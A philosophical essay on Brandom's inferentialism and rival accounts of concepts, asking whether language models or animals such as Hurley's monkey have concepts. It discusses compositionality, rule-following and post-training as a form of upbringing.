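Brandom argues that if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p, anyone committed to p is thereby committed to q. To be committed to a claim is partly to be responsible for defending it when someone challenges it, and a challenge is an incompatible claim that the challenger has some right to make. Anything that challenges "the coin conducts electricity" also challenges "the coin is copper", so a speaker who takes responsibility for defending the claim that it is copper also takes responsibility for answering every challenge to the claim that it conducts. Brandom makes a parallel argument about authority, on which a speaker who licenses others to repeat that the coin is copper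 also licenses them to say that it conducts.

The definition gives sensible results only for speakers whose language is expressive enough. In a language with no way to deny that a coin conducts electricity, I(q) would be empty, and every claim would entail that the coin conducts electricity. To credit a model with this entailment, an experimenter would have to test a wide range of claims that exclude conducting electricity, but a single failure would count against it.

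### Inferences that further information can defeat

"It is a cat" is a good reason for "it has four legs", but doesn't entail it on this definition, because having three legs is incompatible with having four but compatible with being a cat. Most everyday inferences are defeasible in this way, meaning that further information can undermine them. Incompatibility entailment cannot capture them, because adding premises never undoes it. For example, if being made of glass rules out being copper, it also rules out being copper and painted blue.

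*Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2025), by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom, deals with defeasible inference. Horty (2026) notes in a review that inferentialist work on logic often leads to a constructivist view of mathematics, whereas Brandom's version is centred on empirical language. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, explains that the basic relation, Γ |∼ Δ, means that nobody can coherently assert everything in the set Γ while denying everything in the set Δ. This relation covers both what supports a claim and what rules it out. If Δ contains a single claim, the claims in Γ are a reason for it, and if Δ is empty, the claims in Γ are incompatible.

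Hlobil and Brandom's only general requirement, called Containment, is that nobody can coherently assert and deny the same claim. They do not require that a good inference stay good when premises are added. For example, "it is a cat" supports "it has four legs", but not once "it has lost a leg" is added.

They also give up the rule that good inferences can always be chained. This is more surprising, but the Topos Institute points out that chaining, under mild assumptions, brings back the rule that extra premises never do any harm. The cat shows how. Assume that a set of premises supports "if A then B" exactly when those premises together with A support B. Then:

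1. "It is a cat" supports "it has four legs".
2. By Containment, "it is a cat", "it has four legs" and "it has lost a leg" together support "it has four legs".
3. By the rule for "if", "it is a cat" and "it has four legs" support "if it has lost a leg, it has four legs".
4. Chaining steps 1 and 3, "it is a cat" supports "if it has lost a leg, it has four legs".
5. By the rule for "if" again, "it is a cat" and "it has lost a leg" support "it has four legs".

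The last step is clearly wrong, and Hlobil and Brandom block it by rejecting the chaining in step 4. The logical words do not cause the error. Allen reports that adding them does not change the relations among the original claims, and that every argument valid in classical logic remains good.

### Holism and compositionality

People understand sentences they have never met before. The usual explanation is that language is compositional: the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1991 that inferential roles are not compositional. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, retell their example. Suppose people accept the inference from "it is a brown cow" to "it is dangerous". The inference is then part of the inferential role of "brown cow", but it doesn't come from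 the role of "brown" or the role of "cow". If meanings are compositional and inferential roles are not, then meanings are not inferential roles. Fodor and Lepore said that the danger was a fact about brown cows and had nothing to do with meaning.

An inferentialist could agree, and count only inferences that are good because of what the words mean. They would then have to separate these from inferences that merely reflect what people believe about cows, and W. V. Quine had argued that nobody can do this. Brandom doesn't try to separate them, and in the yacht example an ordinary fact about one harbour helps to settle what a speaker is committed to.

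Brandom replies that languages are less compositional than philosophers suppose. "Red" and "raspberry" together support "ripe", though neither does so alone. So we can't work out the role of "red raspberry" from the separate roles of "red" and "raspberry", but we can work it out from how the two claims behave in combination. Similarly, the rule for "if" fixes the role of a conditional by how its parts behave alongside other premises. He argues in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) that this is enough to explain how people understand new compound sentences.

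That is a good answer for sentences built with "if", "not" and "and". It explains less about simple claims, because a speaker still has to know what follows from them in combination, and there are too many combinations to learn one at a time. Twenty simple claims form more than a million possible sets of premises. A speaker must be generalising somehow, and Fodor and Lepore could say that she does it by knowing what "brown" and "cow" mean.

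The objection from holism is about communication. If what someone means by a word depends on every inference she accepts, then people with different beliefs never mean quite the same thing. Ben knows who owns the raspberries and Ana doesn't, so they would mean different things by "raspberry". Brandom answers that people can understand each other without having the same contents in mind. Ben can work out both what Ana's claim commits her to, given what he believes, and what she would take it to commit her to, and he can move between the two. Brandom judges an interpretation by how fluently it lets people converse. A critic can reply that Ben could not compare these two views of Ana's claim unless he already knew which claim they were views of.

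### McDowell's objection to starting from inference

McDowell and Brandom agree that concepts belong in the space of reasons, but they disagree about whether one can explain concepts by starting with inference. Brandom begins with the norms of a social practice, builds inferential roles out of them, and explains truth and reference in terms of those roles. McDowell objects that the arguments against starting with representation don't support starting with inference, because one can reject both starting points. To see why "this is red" supports "this is ripe", a person must already understand these as claims about the colour and condition of a fruit.

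MacFarlane argues that wanting to explain meaning through use gives a philosopher no special reason to choose inference as the basic notion. Brandom recommends inferentialism partly because it connects meaning with use, but Davidson also connected the two while taking truth as his basic notion.

MacFarlane also imagines scorekeepers who never talk about commitments or entitlements, only about which sentences are in the red column of a notebook and which are in the yellow one. He says they are still clearly playing Brandom's game. Someone on McDowell's side could use this against Brandom by arguing that a person might learn the rules for moving sentences between the columns, in a language she doesn't know, without grasping what any of them meant.

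Brandom would answer that the full game connects sentences with things. Players respond to what they see by making claims, and they respond to some of their own commitments by acting. If Ben treats Ana as a reliable reporter of colours, he takes her claim that the berry is red as a reason to say so himself. This partly answers the charge, which Arai and Tsugawa attribute to McDowell among others, that inferentialism "loses the world". But it will not satisfy McDowell about experience, because on this account Ana's reliability gives Ben a reason, while what Ana sees merely causes her to speak.

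### Brandom's argument about artificial intelligence

Brandom (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, a lecture that became the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing*, considers what one must be able to do in order to count as saying something. One ambition of AI research was to build this ability out of simpler ones by means of an algorithm, much as someone who can multiply and subtract can learn to do long division. None of the simpler abilities would require language. Brandom doubts that this is possible, and his main reason concerns changes of mind:

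1. Anyone who uses language has many beliefs, and has to update them when one changes.
2. Almost any belief might bear on any other, depending on what else the person believes.
3. Language lets people describe endlessly many properties, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to any given question.
4. Nobody can check them all, so a thinker has to ignore nearly all of them without ignoring the few that matter.
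5. A creature without language cannot describe these properties and so never has to ignore them. The ability to ignore them is therefore not among the simpler abilities, and there is no evident way to build it from them.

Fodor's invented word "fridgeon" shows how bad the problem could be. Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on. Switching it on therefore gives every particle a new property, but a sensible thinker ignores the change.

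This argument gives grounds for doubt but doesn't prove impossibility. Brandom doesn't dislike formal methods, either. In an interview with 3:AM, *between saying and doing*, he recalls hoping in the early 1970s that the new formal tools might explain how people understand one another, even though that understanding is not itself like algebra. In the 2008 book he also allows that abilities can be acquired through training, as when children learn to talk without anyone first breaking the ability down into steps.

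Language models are hard to place in this division. Developers train them instead of writing rules about what to ignore, but a trained model computes each answer through a long series of additions and multiplications, none of which requires language. If a model could update its claims as well as a person can, then an algorithm of the kind Brandom doubted would exist, even though it came from training and nobody could explain how it worked.

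A defender of Brandom might object that the ability isn't the model's own, because it learnt from text by people who already knew what to ignore. But children also learn from such people, and the origin of an ability doesn't settle whether it can be broken down into simpler steps. The defender would do better to show that models ignore the wrong things. The trick question about feathers is a small example, because familiar wording has led models to overlook a change that mattered. Still, such failures only weakly support a claim about what no algorithm could do, because later models may not share them.

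Brandom's theory does not in principle exclude computers from having concepts. He ends his 2015 paper by saying what structure the practices of extraterrestrials or digital computers would need for them to count as possible partners in conversation. In his 2018 lectures, he mentions the prospects for conceptual understanding in computers that feel nothing. *Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025) distinguishes what a person says, such as that cats are mammals, from her act of saying it. Applied to a chatbot, this distinction would allow its output to express that cats are mammals while leaving open whether anything had made the claim.

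### Causal roles and normative roles

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, also explain meaning by role, but by a different sort of role. They are answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people's messages, but could not pick out a coconut because it has never seen one.

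Piantadosi and Hill reply that a word often doesn't get its meaning from what it refers to. If a country made postage stamps of clear glass, or tracked them entirely online, people who had never considered such stamps would still recognise them, because they know that a stamp is something one buys to have a letter delivered. The concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to payment, letters and delivery, which is why people knew at once, when credit cards appeared, that they could use them to buy stamps. A model could learn such relations from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

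They cite some evidence that this happens from a 2021 study, in which a model trained only on text had recovered much of the way colours are arranged by similarity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes their argument among three main replies to sceptics, and mentions "prime number" as a concept that people do not ground directly in perception either.

For Piantadosi and Hill, a concept's role depends on which internal states actually lead to which others. For Brandom, it depends on what a speaker is committed to and entitled to. The difference matters when someone's beliefs conflict. Brandom describes a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that the bacteria in a sample are *E. coli*. She then applies a stain, and they turn purple, which *E. coli* should not do in this test. She is now committed to incompatible claims and entitled to neither. Brandom's theory of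 content can describe her position, though it doesn't settle whether she should distrust the stain or the symptoms. He argues that a theory that identifies beliefs by their effects cannot easily describe it, because she cannot be in two states whose defining effects exclude each other.

The same problem could arise with the chatbot. Suppose researchers found that its internal states for "7 divides 91" and "91 is prime" regularly occurred together. If only causal relations matter, perhaps the chatbot has no false belief about primes, but has a slightly different concept that applies to 91. Piantadosi and Hill could say that it has made a mistake because its states are related to each other differently from people's. But in arithmetic it is easy to see that matching people is not the same as being right, since many people also think that 91 is prime.

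Arai and Tsugawa look for the missing norms in post-training. From people's rankings of answers, developers train a second network, the reward model. For a given prompt x, it learns to give the preferred answer y₁ a higher score than the rejected answer y₂. It does this by minimising

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, this quantity is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the quantity is about 2.13, and training adjusts the reward model more strongly. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low rating as a sanction in Brandom's sense, so that the model learns within a practice in which people treat some answers as correct.

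Ratings change what a model says, but people may prefer an answer because it is polite or because it agrees with them. In Brandom's game, a speaker is open to sanctions if she lacks entitlement to her claim, however polite she is. He also distinguishes what people treat as correct from what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa observe that if developers replaced "apples are red" with "apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, the model would probably come to repeat the new claim. They conclude that truth for a chatbot is best understood as a kind of consensus between it and its users. If so, the model could not be wrong about apples as long as its users and raters approved of what it said.

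They try to keep the difference by distinguishing two points of view. An outside observer sees only dispositions to say one thing or another, while participants see norms they ought to follow. This helps only if a model is a participant, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts as rational agents do. Their claim that models make material inferences has a similar gap. No one gives a model a logical rule for getting from "it is an apple" to "it is a fruit", but a material inference is a good inference, and the same training can also teach a model bad ones.

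### Asking a model for incompatibilities

Allen's system, Elenchus, applies some of these ideas. A person states what she accepts and denies about a subject, and a language model looks for tensions, which are sets of her statements that nobody could coherently maintain together. If she agrees that a set is in tension, she withdraws or refines a statement, and the system records the corresponding implication. If she disagrees, the system drops the proposed tension.

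Allen tried this with 350 words from the specification of PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The model extracted ten commitments from the text and raised seven challenges. An expert who had co-edited the PROV specifications answered them. By the end there were nineteen commitments and nine accepted implications, and the expert had withdrawn one claim made during the exchange. Six of the seven challenges matched difficulties that a 2015 study had reconstructed from the working group's records, which included 8,820 emails.

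This is some evidence that a model can find the places where a position needs defending. But the 2015 study was published long before the experiment, so the model's training data may have included it or discussions of it. Allen describes the session as an illustration and says that it didn't test whether the model could find problems new to an expert. Also, the person alone decides which incompatibilities are real, and nobody checks whether the model would avoid them in its own answers.

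Allen reports that the resulting implications were defeasible and did not always chain, as Hlobil and Brandom's theory allows. These results follow from how the system keeps its records. Apart from trivial cases in which the same statement is on both sides, it counts an implication as good only if the expert accepted that exact implication. When someone adds a premise, the system rejects the new implication because it isn't on record, even though nobody asked the expert about it. To test whether a model understands defeat, an experimenter would have to ask about particular added premises. The model should stop concluding that a cat has four legs when it learns that the cat has lost one, but not when it learns that the cat is asleep.

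## Can a system pass one test and fail the other?

A model might conclude that a cat has four legs, then drop that conclusion when told that the cat has lost one. This would show some sensitivity to reasons. The same model might still be unable to think about the legs of a table, and would then fail Evans's test of free recombination. If every system that passed one test also passed the other, it would hardly matter which test people used. The accompanying table gives a candidate for each combination of results.

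| | Responds to reasons | Does not respond to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Recombines freely | A pupil who stops calling 91 prime when she sees that 7 divides it | A program that prints every grammatical sentence from a list of words |
| Does not recombine freely | A monkey that reasons about rank but not about fruit | A thermostat |

Given 100 names of numbers and 100 predicates, the program prints 10,000 sentences. They include both "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime", and objections don't change its output, so it fails the test of responsiveness to reasons. It passes the recombination test only if printing a well-formed sentence counts as entertaining a thought. Evans requires understanding the thought, and by that standard the program fails the recombination test too.

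A daydreamer would be a better example. She imagines that 12 is prime, works out that 3 could not then divide it, and moves on to another daydream without ever asking what to believe. She understands new combinations of concepts but has no beliefs to revise. Such a mind may not be possible. Davidson would say that nobody can have thoughts without having many beliefs, most of them true.

### Animals with reasons in only some contexts

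Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons that they cannot carry over to other settings. In *Making sense of animals*, she develops the argument by imagining a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C. The monkey infers that A dominates C and uses this knowledge in pursuing various goals. But when tree A has more fruit than tree B, and tree B has more than tree C, she cannot infer that tree A has more than tree C. Hurley presents this only as a possibility, which she says is all her argument needs.

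Hurley sets two conditions for saying that an animal acts for its own reasons. One is that its perceptions and goals combine flexibly to produce its actions. Rats meet this condition in some of their behaviour. They press a lever less once pressing no longer brings food, but they keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when doing so stops the food from coming. She follows researchers who count only the pressing as intentional action.

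The other condition is that the animal can make mistakes. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, but nothing about it determines whether it is pursuing one target badly or another one well. Hurley thinks an animal's evolutionary history can determine this, because it gives the animal's abilities functions they can fail to fulfil. She admits this argument is not conclusive. Millière and Buckner note that a learning process can also give a state a function, so training might give a model's states functions, as evolution does for the monkey's abilities.

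Her best real example is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom Sarah Boysen had taught the numerals 1 to 4. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of candies. Another chimpanzee got the candies in that dish, and Sheba got the candies in the other. She kept pointing to the dish with more candies, at a rate well above chance. When Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number and so got more candies. When Boysen switched back to candies, Sheba went back to choosing the larger number.

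Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she did not have when she faced the candies. But perhaps Sheba had the reason in both cases and could not resist pointing at food. In a later experiment with five chimpanzees, three did as well when choosing between a numeral and candies as when choosing between two numerals. Hurley thinks this favours her explanation, because if the problem were self-control, candies should be harder to resist when the alternative is only a numeral. Hurley allows that neither explanation may fit every animal. If Sheba's problem was self-control, her case is not a good example of a reason confined to one context.

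People's reasoning also depends on context. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, and at least nine in ten people get it wrong. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that testing it means looking for cheats. Hurley says that people have a general ability that they do not always use, and that their language gives evidence of it. She does not conclude that they lack concepts. A defender of the monkey could ask why the monkey should not get the same benefit of the doubt.

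Hurley also grants that one could say the monkey has rudimentary concepts that work only in some contexts, and that this would change the wording of her view more than its substance. Sterelny raises a deeper objection in *Charting control-space*. He agrees that much lies between a rational agent and a machine that merely responds to stimuli, but he doubts that everyday psychological notions are the right way to describe it. If he is right, asking whether the monkey responds to reasons may not be a good way to find out what she can do.

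### Does inference require reusable parts?

In a letter of 1896, the logician Gottlob Frege observed that people can communicate as long as each whole sentence has a sense, but that inference also requires the same expression to occur in two sentences and mean the same thing in both. *The nonconceptual content of experience* (Tim Crane, 1992) applies this to thought. Someone who believes that *a* is F, that *b* is F, and that *a* is not *b* will tend to believe that at least two things are F. If her beliefs had no parts, nothing would explain why this inference is valid. So her beliefs must share an element, which Crane takes to be the concept F.

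Some inferences don't require shared parts. In the international code of signals, flag G means "I require a pilot" and flag H means "I have a pilot on board". A harbourmaster whose thoughts about ships consisted only of such whole messages could still treat G as a reason to send a boat, and H as a reason to stop preparing it. Brandom's definition of entailment by incompatibility would also apply to the flags, because it concerns whole claims. But the harbourmaster would have to learn each connection separately. Crane's argument shows that a thinker needs parts to make inferences that follow a general pattern, but not that she needs them to make any inference at all.

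Even inferences that follow a pattern do not require free recombination. Hurley's monkey must keep track of A, B and C from one thought to the next, so her thoughts about rank have parts that recur, but she can't use the same pattern to reason about fruit.

Crane adds that his argument concerns relations between beliefs and leaves the mechanism open. A giant look-up table could list the conclusion "at least two things are F" in the entry for the three premises. It would store every such conclusion separately, so changing one entry would not affect the others. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes systems that do better than this, using an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. In Davies's account, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when an internal structure that captures the rule causes the behaviour that fits it, even if the rule is not written down anywhere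 in the system. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can, but describes the evidence that some already do as preliminary.

### Brandom's derivation of the parts of sentences

Brandom also gets parts from inferences, but he starts with sentences. His argument, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a whole sentence can be a premise or a conclusion, so sentences come first.
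2. Some good inferences replace one expression with another. "Mark Twain wrote novels" supports "Samuel Clemens wrote novels", because they were the same man.
3. The replacement leaves a frame, "… wrote novels", which stays the same in both sentences. The inference therefore divides the sentence into a name and a predicate.
4. Replacing a name works in both directions. Replacing a predicate may work in only one, since "Twain strolled" supports "Twain moved" but not the reverse.
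5. A speaker who accepts that Twain was Clemens is committed to the replacement in any number of sentences, including ones nobody has yet uttered.

Brandom then argues that names could not work in one direction only. Suppose one could always replace "Twain" with "Clemens" but could not always go back. For some frame F, then, F(Clemens) would not support F(Twain). In a language that contains "not", "it is not the case that F" is also a frame. So not-F(Twain) would have to support not-F(Clemens). But that inference is good only if F(Clemens) supports F(Twain), which it does not. (Sentences about what people believe need separate treatment, since someone may not know that Twain was Clemens.)

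If the derivation works, the practice of reasoning explains why sentences have reusable parts. It explains less about why speakers can combine those parts freely. Brandom's procedure identifies the frame "… is dominant" in a sentence about one monkey and the name "tree A" in a sentence about fruit. The procedure alone doesn't explain why a speaker who has both can combine them, or why she can apply to trees a pattern of reasoning she learnt by thinking about monkeys.

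### Does a new combination bring its consequences with it?

According to Crane, nobody can have just one belief about cheese. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must also believe that it is edible, and arguably that it is made of milk, or her belief would not be about cheese. The same seems true of thoughts that combine concepts in new ways. If a pupil claims to be thinking that 12 is prime but sees no conflict with 3 dividing 12, it is doubtful that she is thinking that 12 is prime.

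This means that Evans's test, read strictly, includes some of the other test. Knowing what it would be for 12 to be prime involves knowing some of what would follow, but not all of it, since nobody knows everything that follows from any claim. A beginner can understand what a prime number is without realizing that there must be infinitely many of them. It is hard to say which consequences a person must know, and Quine's doubts about separating the meaning of a word from beliefs about the world apply here too.

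The two tests stop overlapping when a thinker has to change her mind. The daydreamer sees that 3 cannot divide a prime number greater than 3, but she never gives up a belief because of it. Rational responsiveness is therefore best understood as an addition to free recombination rather than a rival, since the two are compatible. It also helps explain recombination, because general patterns of inference require thoughts to have parts. But if a creature like Hurley's monkey is possible, a thinker can respond to reasons without being able to combine those parts freely.

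### Inference without language

Brandom's derivation begins with sentences, and he holds that only creatures who can give and ask for reasons have thoughts with propositional content. Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, accepts much of the theory but rejects this restriction. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says propositions are what can serve as premises and conclusions of inferences. Griffin finds nothing in this that requires speech. He agrees that a social practice of giving reasons is sufficient for content, but says Brandom has not shown that it is necessary.

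One of Griffin's examples comes from a 1967 article by Robert Kirk, who imagined a species of ingenious engineers with no language and no society. Such a creature might see a plank crack under a stone and choose a thicker plank for the next bridge. Griffin also points out that very experienced human hunters often cannot explain what they are doing, and he asks whether anyone needs to be able to use quantifiers to have a belief about where a rabbit is. He cites studies of apes that seem to reason by exclusion, though he says researchers have reached little agreement about how to interpret such results.

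Scorekeeping may not need language either. Researchers trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced in the hive to show where the platform was, no others joined them, but many did after the researchers towed it to the far shore. One interpretation is that the bees in the hive knew where the lake was and did not believe there was food on it. In Brandom's terms, they would have recognised the dancers' commitment without taking it on. Griffin does not rest his case on this interpretation, and a simpler explanation could be that bees do not fly to locations over water.

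Bermúdez and Macpherson argue in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* that being sensitive to good inferences is not enough for having a concept. On their view, the thinker must also be able to justify the inference, which only a language user can do. If they are right, Kirk's engineers have no concept of thickness, however well they build. But this extra requirement gives no reason to think that the engineers' thoughts lack parts, because Crane's argument that thoughts have parts doesn't mention language.

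The step in Brandom's derivation that uses "not" is a better reason to think that language matters. That step would not apply to a creature that could not represent the denial of a thought. An ape that looks in the second cup after finding the first empty might have something like denial, or it might just search wherever it has not yet looked.

### Four proposals between the two tests

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, contrasts beliefs with states that help to produce them but are not beliefs. For example, English speakers may store rules of grammar that help them judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Suppose a speaker stores such a rule and believes that if English has this rule, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She will not conclude from the stored rule that Chomsky is mistaken, but a linguist who also believes that English has the rule probably will. Stich calls beliefs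 "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any of them can lead to almost any other. People can also normally become conscious of their beliefs and report them.

Stich's subject was belief, but his distinction suggests a test for concepts. A representation would be a concept if it occurred in states that could be reported and were widely connected to other states by inference. The linguist would then have the concept of a noun phrase, while an ordinary speaker might have only a representation that helped her understand sentences. We can at least imagine one feature without the other. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is ready to judge that the rule holds, and believes that Chomsky is mistaken if it does, but is not disposed to infer that he is mistaken. On Stich's account, it is unclear whether she believes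 the rule.

Crane asks for less, since he takes concepts to be whatever parts of a thinker's states are needed to explain her inferences, and does not require those inferences to extend to every subject. He denies that perception is conceptual because, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows, it does not respond to evidence. Someone who has measured the lines can sensibly say that they look unequal but are not, but it would be absurd for her to say "I believe they are unequal, but they are not". For Crane, then, a state can be evidence for a belief without having conceptual content. Heck also denies that every state that plays a part in reasoning must be conceptual.

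Elisabeth Camp proposed in 2009 that a thinker has concepts if she can entertain many recombinations of what she can represent without being confronted by the things she is representing. A bee's dance can combine many directions with many distances, but a bee that danced only about places it had just visited would not meet this condition. An animal without language might meet it by planning, because a plan represents a situation that does not exist yet. Recombination is useful to a thinker who meets Camp's condition because she can consider possibilities before she encounters them. The condition doesn't require her to evaluate her reasons for what she thinks.

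In Nicholas Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), a concept is a label that can be combined with others and that also gives access to separate stores of information. Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, illustrates this view with the concept of lavender. Someone can use it in an abstract inference, from "lavender is a purple plant" to "some plants are purple." The same concept also calls up the smell of the flowers and the movements involved in picking them. A person deciding whether to plant lavender by her front door can imagine how it would look there and the sound of bees as she leaves the house. She can decide based on this imagined scene without first turning it into a list of premises.

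### Where language models fall

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either could not explain how thinkers recombine ideas systematically or would do so only by imitating a classical computer, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Researchers have since tested networks on artificial languages, where they can control which combinations occur in training. Millière and Buckner report that the results depend on what is new in the test. In a 2022 study, transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, scored almost perfectly when familiar words appeared in new places in familiar structures, but failed almost completely when the structure was new. For example, a network that had seen phrases such as "on the table" attached only to the object of a sentence might have to attach one to the subject.

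Later work made this failure look less fundamental. A 2024 study found that accidental features of the tests, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence, had misled the networks. The networks did significantly better when the researchers removed these features from the training data without changing the meanings. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial tasks, each with its own rules. It learnt to work out new rules from a few examples, matched human accuracy, and made some of the same mistakes as people.

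Critics replied in 2023 and 2025 that Lake and Baroni's network failed on trivial variations and could not handle more repetitions than its training included. They concluded that it had learnt sophisticated pattern matching rather than rules. A 2023 study of the inner workings of language models found that they mark which attribute belongs to which thing by adding a shared signal to both, which would help a model to keep "red" with the cup and "green" with the book. In 2025, researchers identified circuits in specially trained transformers that store and retrieve the values of variables. These findings count against the claim that such networks cannot combine parts systematically. They do not show that chatbots can do so without limit, but Evans allowed that human thought, too, only approximates his ideal.

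The proposals give different verdicts on the monkey and on a model that has learnt only from text:

| What having a concept requires | Hurley's monkey, on rank | A text-only language model |
|---|---|---|
| Forming new combinations | No | Yes |
| Understanding new combinations | No | Disputed |
| Wide inferential connections and conscious access | No | Some connections; access unknown |
| Parts that explain inferences | Yes | Yes, if it has beliefs |
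| Recombination away from the thing represented | Only if she can think about absent rivals | Yes, but too easily |
| An interface with sensory and other information | Possibly | No |

A text-only model passes Camp's test too easily because it never encounters the things its words describe. Camp meant the test for creatures that begin by responding to what is in front of them. Passing it is informative about those creatures because they might have been unable to respond to anything else. Whether a model has concepts depends on whether it represents cats or primes at all.

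Fisher argues that language models fail Shea's test because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender and therefore cannot simulate doing so. Her argument is strong for lavender and a text-only model. Like McDowell's demand for experience, it is weaker for prime numbers and for models that also accept pictures. Fisher also says models seem to have nothing like a long-term memory for facts.

A 2022 study that Budding describes counts against this last point. Researchers altered a model's internal associations so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model's answers then put the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. The model had evidently stored something about the tower's location and used it to answer a different question. By Stich's standard this is a small amount of integration, since getting from Berlin to the gate takes only a short inference. In a test closer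 to his Chomsky example, researchers would tell the altered model that if the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, a certain guidebook is out of date, and then ask about the guidebook without mentioning the tower.

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, an abstract for a January 2026 talk, says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural system. It gives no data, but the verdicts on the monkey and the model already show such a difference. The monkey can reason a little but cannot apply that reasoning elsewhere, while the model can write about almost anything but may not be reasoning about any of it. Someone who thinks that producing new sentences is enough for having concepts will say that the model has them and the monkey doesn't, while someone who follows Shea could say the reverse. For McDowell, the monkey fails because she cannot step back from her inclinations,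 and the verdict on the model depends on whether it changes its answers because of the reasons people give it.

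## Acting for a reason and merely conforming to one

A pupil might withdraw her claim that 91 is prime because she sees that 7 divides it, or because her teacher frowns. If the teacher frowns only at mistakes, the pupil's answers will be equally good either way. But in the second case she conforms to the rule that a prime has no divisors besides 1 and itself without following it. McDowell's verdict on language models depends on this difference, which philosophers have found hard to explain even for people.

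### The rule-following dilemma

Someone can have a rule in mind and still misapply it. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined a pupil told to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he is going on in the same way, because he took the instruction to mean adding 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that. The teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, but he could misunderstand that one too, so following a rule cannot always depend on having another rule for how to apply it.

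Perhaps following a rule is only a matter of behaving regularly. But any finite stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2n, and they also fit

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

which gives 34 as the fifth number. Whatever the pupil writes next, some formula covers it. An account that mentions only his behaviour therefore gives nobody grounds for calling any of it a mistake.

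Brandom calls these two views "regulism" and "regularism". Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, explains how Brandom tries to avoid both. Brandom holds that norms are implicit in what people do before anyone states them, and that a performance is correct or incorrect because people treat it that way. He rejects the community as a whole as the judge of correctness, since only its individual members can assess anything and they may disagree. He also rejects appealing to experts, because being an expert means having authority, which is already a normative notion.

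### Sellars on trained behaviour

Sellars faced a version of the first problem in the 1950s. If learning a language means learning to obey the rules for its words, and those rules are sentences, a child would need to know a language before she could learn one.

He answered by distinguishing rules for judging things from rules for acting. "Clocks ought to strike on the hour" is a rule for judging clocks. Clocks don't follow it, but it implies that whoever looks after a clock ought to make it strike on the hour. Similarly, adults think that a child ought to say "red" of red things and ought not to call them green as well. At first, only the adults act on this rule. They praise and correct the child until she speaks as she should, although she has no thought of conforming to a rule.

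In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars defined pattern-governed behaviour as behaviour whose pattern exists because training has strengthened the tendency to conform to it and weakened the tendency to depart from it. Waggish quotes this definition in the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* and compares the process to evolution.

On this solution, the adults' standard helps explain the child's behaviour, so she makes a mistake when she calls a tomato green. She doesn't need to know the rule to break it. Later she learns to state the rule, and then she can correct other people and herself.

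Sellars's account is less informative about what a learner has learnt. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars explains meaning by rule-governed moves and transitions but never makes clear what these are. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the account to machines, because it is hard to check whether a machine makes such moves without knowing what counts as one.

### Post-training as an upbringing

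Post-training fits Sellars's definition quite well. Developers and raters have views about how a chatbot ought to answer, and an algorithm strengthens the model's tendency to answer that way. Pretraining fits less well, since it rewards a model for predicting whatever comes next in the text, true or false. Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Mollo and Millière that predicting text seems unsuited to giving a network's internal states the function of representing the world. Training on people's preferences might do so, since it preserves states partly because they contribute to accurate answers.

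Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends the opposite view, which he finds in the article he discusses. On this view, adults who correct a child treat her as having made a commitment she must answer for. Developers only adjust a model until it reproduces statistical patterns, even when they add human feedback.

A rater who prefers one of two answers doesn't ask anyone to defend the one she rejects, and the model receives no explanation from her. Parents also correct very young children who cannot yet owe anyone a reason, and on Sellars's account those early corrections work by reinforcement. An upbringing differs from a model's training because the child eventually joins the people who do the correcting. Developers do use models to grade other models' answers, but this grading could be one more trained pattern. It would look more like joining the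 practice if a model could find a fault in the standards it had learnt to apply and give a good reason for changing them.

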